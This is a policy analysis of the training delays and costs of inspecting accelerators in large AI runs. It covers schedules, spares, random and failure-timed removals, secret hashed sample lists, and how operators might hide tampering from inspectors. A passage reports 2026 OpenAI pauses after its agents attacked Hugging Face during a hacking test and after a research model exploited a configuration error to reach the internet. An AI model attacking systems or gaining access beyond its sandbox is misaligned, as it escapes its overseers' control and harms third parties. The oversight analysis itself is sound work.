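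| Missing capacity, as time lost by the whole run | 284 × 2 days / 2,048 = 399 minutes | 295 × 2 days / 12,288 = 69 minutes |
| Crashes on return | 2.84 × 24 = 68 minutes | 2.95 × 28 = 83 minutes |
| Total | 8.9 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Delay | 0.41% | 0.22% |

The smaller run loses 0.05% to stops and 0.31% to missing capacity. If each stop took 10 minutes, the loss to stops would be 0.10%. The larger run has six times as many servers and takes twice as long to restart, but inspections delay it only about half as much because the sample is almost the same size and each absent server is a much smaller share of the run.

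Numerical faults could change these totals more than anything else in the table. If we assume that one returned server in 100 silently corrupts the training and that each case means discarding 8 hours of work, the delay on either run would grow by about 1.1 percentage points, or by only 0.1 points if the rate were one in 1,000.

### What counts as a material delay

Proposals for inspecting AI hardware do not seem to include a limit on how much delay a developer should have to accept. The table uses assumed limits of 0.1%, 1% and 3%, and shows how many stops fit within each in 90 days if the stops are the only loss.

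| Limit | Time lost | Stops of 5 minutes | Stops of 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.2 hours | About 26, or two a week | About 13, or one a week |
| 1% | 21.6 hours | 259, or about three a day | 129, or about ten a week |
| 3% | 64.8 hours | 777, or about nine a day | 388, or about four a day |

The speed of a training run varies even without inspections. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Meta's paper on the model, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, attributes this to higher midday temperatures, which affected how the GPUs adjusted their voltage and clock speed. If inspections delayed a run by 0.1%, nobody would notice it in the throughput records, and even a 1% delay would be hard to see on any one day. Inspections would still push back the planned finishing date, because that date already allows for the daily variation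 but not for inspections.

Losses from failures are a better guide to what developers tolerate. Meta's 32,000-GPU job loses 3–5% of its GPU time to failures, and Salpekar and colleagues write that synchronous training "works fine" at that size. They call an effective training time of 44% "unacceptable". Somewhere between those two cases, the loss becomes large enough for a developer to redesign its training system. An inspection delay of 1% would increase the loss in Meta's job by between a fifth and a third. A delay of 3% could double it, and a developer would have good reason to object.

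Developers sometimes accept much higher overhead for safeguards they chose themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors its most capable models for unauthorised actions during training and testing. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between tasks. Because the estimate doesn't cover all the computing in a training run, it isn't directly comparable with a 20% delay.

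A limit of 1% therefore seems reasonable for routine inspections. It is no larger than the daily variation in Llama 3's training speed and well below the losses Meta accepts from failures. A limit of 0.1% would rule out removing accelerators for 2 days every week on either reference run, even though the run would lose less than 9 hours in three months.

The two sides would also have to agree on the period over which to measure the delay. Wan and colleagues track ByteDance's effective training time over the whole run and over a moving one-hour window. A 10-minute stop lowers the one-hour figure to 83% at best but hardly changes the whole-run figure. An operator could make a light schedule look disruptive by quoting the worst hour, so the limit should apply to the whole run.

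### Comparing schedules

The next table compares several ways to inspect the same samples and two ways to inspect every server. It leaves out faults on return and uses the same stop lengths as before. Unless otherwise noted, spares take over during inspections and do other work between them.

| Schedule | Spares needed at once, smaller and larger run | Delay, smaller run | Delay, larger run |
|---|---|---|---|
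| Weekly batches, checked in place for 4 hours | 22 and 23 | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| Weekly batches, away 2 days | 22 and 23 | 0.36% | 0.15% |
| Monthly batches, away 2 days | 95 and 99 | 0.32% | 0.08% |
| One server at a time, away 2 days | 7 and 7 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| One 8-hour pause of the whole run, sample checked in place | None | 0.37% | 0.38% |
| Weekly batches, never returned or replaced | 284 and 295 by the end | 7.0% | 1.3% |
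| Weekly batches, away 2 days, run waits for them | None | 29% | 29% |
| Every server, weekly batches, checked in place for 4 hours | 158 and 946 | 0.24% | 0.29% |
| Every server, weekly batches, away 2 days | 158 and 946 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Spare servers make the largest difference. If the run has to wait for its own servers to come back, removing them for 2 days every week lengthens it by almost a third. With spares, the same inspections lengthen it by well under 1%.

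An operator with no spares would do better to halt everything once. An 8-hour pause takes up 0.37% of the run, plus one restart. Checking one accelerator in each of 284 servers during the pause would require about 71 inspectors, at Shavit's implied rate of two hours per chip. The owner would also have little chance to move servers out of sight once the pause had begun, because all of them would be stopped at the same time. The main weakness of a single pause is that inspectors would see the state of the hardware on only one day.

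Removing servers in batches matters more on the larger run, because removing them one at a time would mean 295 stops of 10 minutes each, or more than two days in total. Elastic training would reduce the delay of the one-at-a-time schedule from 2.3% to about 0.6%. It would help little with a random batch of 23 servers, which would come from about ten of the twelve replicas.

Inspectors could check every server in place without delaying either run much. Daily batches would require only 23 spares for the smaller run and 137 for the larger, with delays of about 0.5% and 0.9% respectively. Weekly batches would require many more spares. Finding enough inspectors would be harder. At 16 hours of labour per server, checking every server within 90 days would take about 66 full-time inspectors for the smaller run and 400 for the larger, which is more than the IAEA had in 2021.

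The next table varies the time out of service and the restart time for the weekly batches. The 14 days out of service allow for a distant laboratory, and the 30-minute restart allows for spares that are not ready. Both figures are assumptions.

| Time out of service | Restart time | Delay, smaller run | Delay, larger run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5 minutes | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| 4 hours | 10 minutes | 0.13% | 0.10% |
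| 4 hours | 30 minutes | 0.33% | 0.31% |
| 2 days | 5 minutes | 0.36% | 0.10% |
| 2 days | 10 minutes | 0.41% | 0.15% |
| 2 days | 30 minutes | 0.61% | 0.35% |
| 14 days | 5 minutes | 2.2% | 0.42% |
| 14 days | 10 minutes | 2.3% | 0.47% |
| 14 days | 30 minutes | 2.5% | 0.67% |

On the smaller run, time out of service matters most. Keeping each server out for one more day adds 0.15 percentage points to the delay, as much as adding 15 minutes to every restart. On the larger run, an extra day adds only 0.03 points, as much as adding less than 3 minutes to every restart. If a laboratory needs two weeks, the delay would exceed the 1% limit on the smaller run but not on the larger one.

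Sample size has a similar effect, because it multiplies the time out of service. To find tampering with 0.1% of servers instead of 1%, inspectors would need 1,590 servers from the smaller run and 2,714 from the larger. If they took the servers in weekly batches and kept each one for 2 days, they would delay the runs by 1.8% and 0.6%, respectively.

### Fixed dates

The simplest schedule sets every inspection date before the run begins. The operator can then prepare spares, save a checkpoint, and use the same stop to install its own upgrades. Each batch of accelerators returns before the next one leaves, so the run never needs more than one batch of spares.

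If inspection dates are fixed, the owner can prepare for them, for instance by reinstalling the approved firmware the night before. Fixed dates are therefore useful mainly against alterations that take a long time to undo, such as changes to a chip or circuit board.

### Random dates

Inspectors could instead pick one day at random in each week. The number of stops stays the same, but after a visit on Monday the owner knows that nobody will return until the following week. If inspectors drew lots every morning, with a one-in-seven chance of an inspection, the owner could not use a visit today to predict whether they would come tomorrow.

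The number of visits in 90 days would then vary, usually between 7 and 19, though the average would still be about 13. With 10-minute stops, the run would be stopped for about 0.05% to 0.15% of the time. About one batch in seven would also leave a day after the previous one, while the previous batch was still away. The operator would then need 44 spares for a day on the smaller run, or the inspectors would have to accept a short postponement.

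Spreading the sample over many dates also affects which kinds of tampering inspectors can find. A weekly batch of 22 has only about a one-in-five chance of including one of 20 tampered servers in the smaller run. The cumulative chance reaches 95% only if the tampering lasts for the whole run. If the tampering lasts four weeks, four weekly inspections have about a 59% chance of finding it. One monthly batch of 95 during those weeks would do about as well, but an owner could more easily fit a short period of tampering between monthly visits.

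### Planned maintenance

The operators of Llama 3 deliberately stopped its training run about six times a week. If inspectors removed servers during one of those stops each week, they would add no further stops, and the only loss would be the missing capacity. The operator would need to have spares ready, since a stop to change the dataset doesn't normally involve replacing hardware.

Operators already take some servers out of a run for maintenance. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, maintenance on host servers caused 6.2% of unexpected interruptions. At the same rate, maintenance would interrupt the smaller reference run about 26 times in 90 days and the larger about 158 times. Inspectors could examine these servers while they were out of the run, with almost no loss of training time.

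However, the operator decides when to hold maintenance and which servers need it. It could undo any tampering before maintenance, or never send the tampered servers. Maintenance visits let inspectors check seals and serial numbers with little disruption to the run, but they can't replace a random sample.

### Removal at the next failure

Inspectors could also wait until the run fails on its own. ByteDance already does this with non-urgent code updates, stopping the job to install them only if no failure occurs within 24 hours. For urgent bug fixes, it stops the job immediately. Wan and colleagues justify the delay by noting that large runs fail often, so the wait is usually short.

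A batch of servers for inspection could wait in the same way. If interruptions come at random and *m* is the average time between them, the chance that none comes within a time limit D is

e^(−D/*m*)

On the smaller run at Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 server-days, *m* is 5.1 hours. The chance that a day passes without an interruption is then

e^(−24/5.1) = 0.9%

With 13 batches, the inspectors would have to force a stop only about once every eight or nine runs. On the larger run, with an interruption every 51 minutes, a 4-hour limit gives the same 0.9%. Failures tend to cluster, so long gaps between them are probably somewhat more common than this.

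The extra stop adds little downtime because the operator has to restart the run anyway. Many of those restarts already involve replacing hardware. ByteDance's system resolved 82% of the recorded incidents in its dense job and 64% in its mixture-of-experts job by removing machines and restarting. In tests of code updates on 16,384 GPUs, a restart on unchanged machines took 65 seconds. A restart with warm spares probably takes about 70 seconds, so removing a few more servers should add only seconds if enough spares are ready.

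For weekly batches away for 2 days, this removes nearly all the stopped time, which accounts for 0.05 percentage points of the smaller run's 0.36% and 0.10 points of the larger run's 0.15%. It also makes single removals practical. The smaller run would have about 420 interruptions in 90 days, so inspectors could take one server at two of every three interruptions. An average of six or seven servers would then be away at a time, and the operator would need far fewer than 22 spares for most of the run.

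An elastic run benefits less, because inspectors can remove only the failed replica's servers without interrupting a working replica. In the larger run, each replica would fail about 2.4 times a day and would have a 9% chance of getting through a day without failing. If inspectors drew 23 servers at random, they would typically have to stop one replica at the 24-hour limit.

Engineers might object that changing 22 machines at once adds 22 possible causes to check if the run crashes again. If training crashes again after ByteDance's software has replaced machines, the software reverts to an older version of the code, on the assumption that recent code is to blame. A faulty spare could therefore make it discard a good update. Smaller batches reduce this risk, and the inspectors could agree to skip any failure whose cause the engineers had not yet found, as long as the deadline still applied.

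### Limiting the operator's control over the moment

If inspectors wait for a failure, the operator can partly control when they inspect. It can restart the run whenever it likes and call it a repair or an urgent update. It could therefore replace or clean any servers it had tampered with before causing the interruption that lets the inspectors in.

To prevent this, inspectors could choose the servers at random before the wait begins and keep the list secret. They could give the operator a hash of the list combined with a long random number. The operator couldn't work out the list from the hash, but could use it to check later that nobody had changed the list. When the run stops, the inspectors reveal the list and the random number. The operator then knows that the inspectors didn't choose servers to cause trouble, and the inspectors know that the operator had no time to clean only the servers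 on the list.

Even if the list is secret, an operator with enough spares could swap out every tampered server during a single interruption. The deadline therefore has to be short, or the inspectors also have to keep the start of the waiting period secret. They would do this by acting at the first interruption after a random time known only to them. The operator would get no warning, so it would need to keep spares ready at all times, and inspectors would have to be on site or close by.

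A short deadline adds little downtime. If the limit on the smaller run were 4 hours instead of 24, about 46% of batches would reach it without a failure, causing about six forced stops in 90 days. Those stops would total 30 minutes, or 0.02% of the run. ByteDance's 24-hour limit suits code changes, where the developer wants as few extra stops as possible. Inspectors should prefer 4 hours because it gives an owner less time to hide anything.

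| Timing | Stopped time over 90 days, smaller run | Stopped time over 90 days, larger run | What the operator knows or controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 65 minutes | 130 minutes | Knows every date in advance |
| Random dates | Usually 35 to 95 minutes | Usually 70 to 190 minutes | Knows only the notice that inspectors give |
| Planned maintenance | Close to zero | Close to zero | Chooses the date, and often the servers |
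| Next failure, 4-hour limit | About 30 minutes | Close to zero | Can bring the moment forward |

For the smaller run, random dates are worth about half an hour more stopped time than waiting for failures with a 4-hour limit, because the operator has less control over them. On the larger run, waiting for failures saves about 2 hours of stopped time, and failures come so often that a secret starting time would rarely delay an inspection by more than a few hours. If inspectors suspect a particular server, they should stop the run immediately, as ByteDance does for urgent bug fixes.

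### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI twice paused some of its training in 2026 for much longer than any of these schedules would require. The pauses were for safety reasons, not hardware inspection, but they show how long a leading developer has been willing to stop.

The first pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, while taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold longer, restarting on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

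OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company's promise to resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

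A two-week halt would be 15.6% of a 90-day run, and an 11-day halt 12.2%. Two weeks is also about 38 times the 8.9 hours that the smaller reference run would lose to weekly inspections. These comparisons are imperfect because OpenAI paused certain kinds of training but continued smaller-scale work, so many of its accelerators may have been busy throughout. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also chose when each pause began and how long it lasted. An outside inspector would ask for much less time, but the developer would have less say over the timing.

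Pauses of this kind could also let inspectors examine hardware without delaying the run any further. In a two-week pause, seven inspectors working ordinary hours could check one accelerator in each of 284 servers within ten working days. An agreement could require operators to admit inspectors whenever a large run stops for more than, say, two days. Inspectors would still need to visit at other times, because an owner could remove anything incriminating from its servers before announcing a pause.

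### What the delay costs in money

To convert a delay into accelerator-hours, multiply it by the number of accelerators and the planned length of the run. A 1% delay on the smaller run is

0.01 × 16,384 × 2,160 = about 354,000 accelerator-hours

and on the larger run it is about 2.1 million. Rental prices give a rough value for this time. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two prices for the H100 in mid-October. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, based on 36 listings. The table uses the transaction price, since it reflects what customers paid. The advertised rate would raise every cost by 29%.

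| Delay | Smaller run: accelerator-hours | Smaller run: cost | Larger run: accelerator-hours | Larger run: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35,000 | $97,000 | 212,000 | $580,000 |
| Weekly batches away 2 days, including crashes (0.41% and 0.22%) | 145,000 | $400,000 | 461,000 | $1.3 million |
| 1% | 354,000 | $970,000 | 2.1 million | $5.8 million |
| 3% | 1.1 million | $2.9 million | 6.4 million | $17.5 million |

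At the same price, all the accelerator time would cost about $97 million for the smaller run and about $580 million for the larger. Weekly inspections take up about half as large a share of the larger run's length as of the smaller's, but they cost more than three times as much. Each inspected server costs about $4,300 in lost computing on the larger run and $1,400 on the smaller. A single stop costs about $45,000 on the larger run and $3,700 on the smaller, so stopping again to collect one forgotten server would be poor value.

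Rental prices can change quickly. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news report, cites the trading platform Ornn's H100 price of $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month. The newer B200 cost $6.75 an hour. At that price, a 1% delay on a run with 98,304 B200s would cost about $14 million. The price also depends on the length of the contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes separate price indices for terms ranging from on-demand rental to five years. A developer that owns its accelerators pays no rent, but it still loses their use.

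These sums leave out inspectors' wages, transport and any spares the operator has to buy. They also leave out the commercial value of finishing earlier, which could matter more to a developer than rent if a competitor is about to release a similar model. A delay of 5 to 9 hours in three months is unlikely to change which developer releases first, but a delay of 3%, or nearly three days, might occasionally.

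Removing servers permanently would cost much more. At Patel and Nishball's higher price of $250,000 for an H100 server, replacing all 284 inspected servers would cost $71 million, almost three-quarters of the rental value of the smaller run. Destructive tests would therefore have to be rare. If inspectors kept one server from each weekly batch and returned the rest, replacements would cost about $3.3 million.
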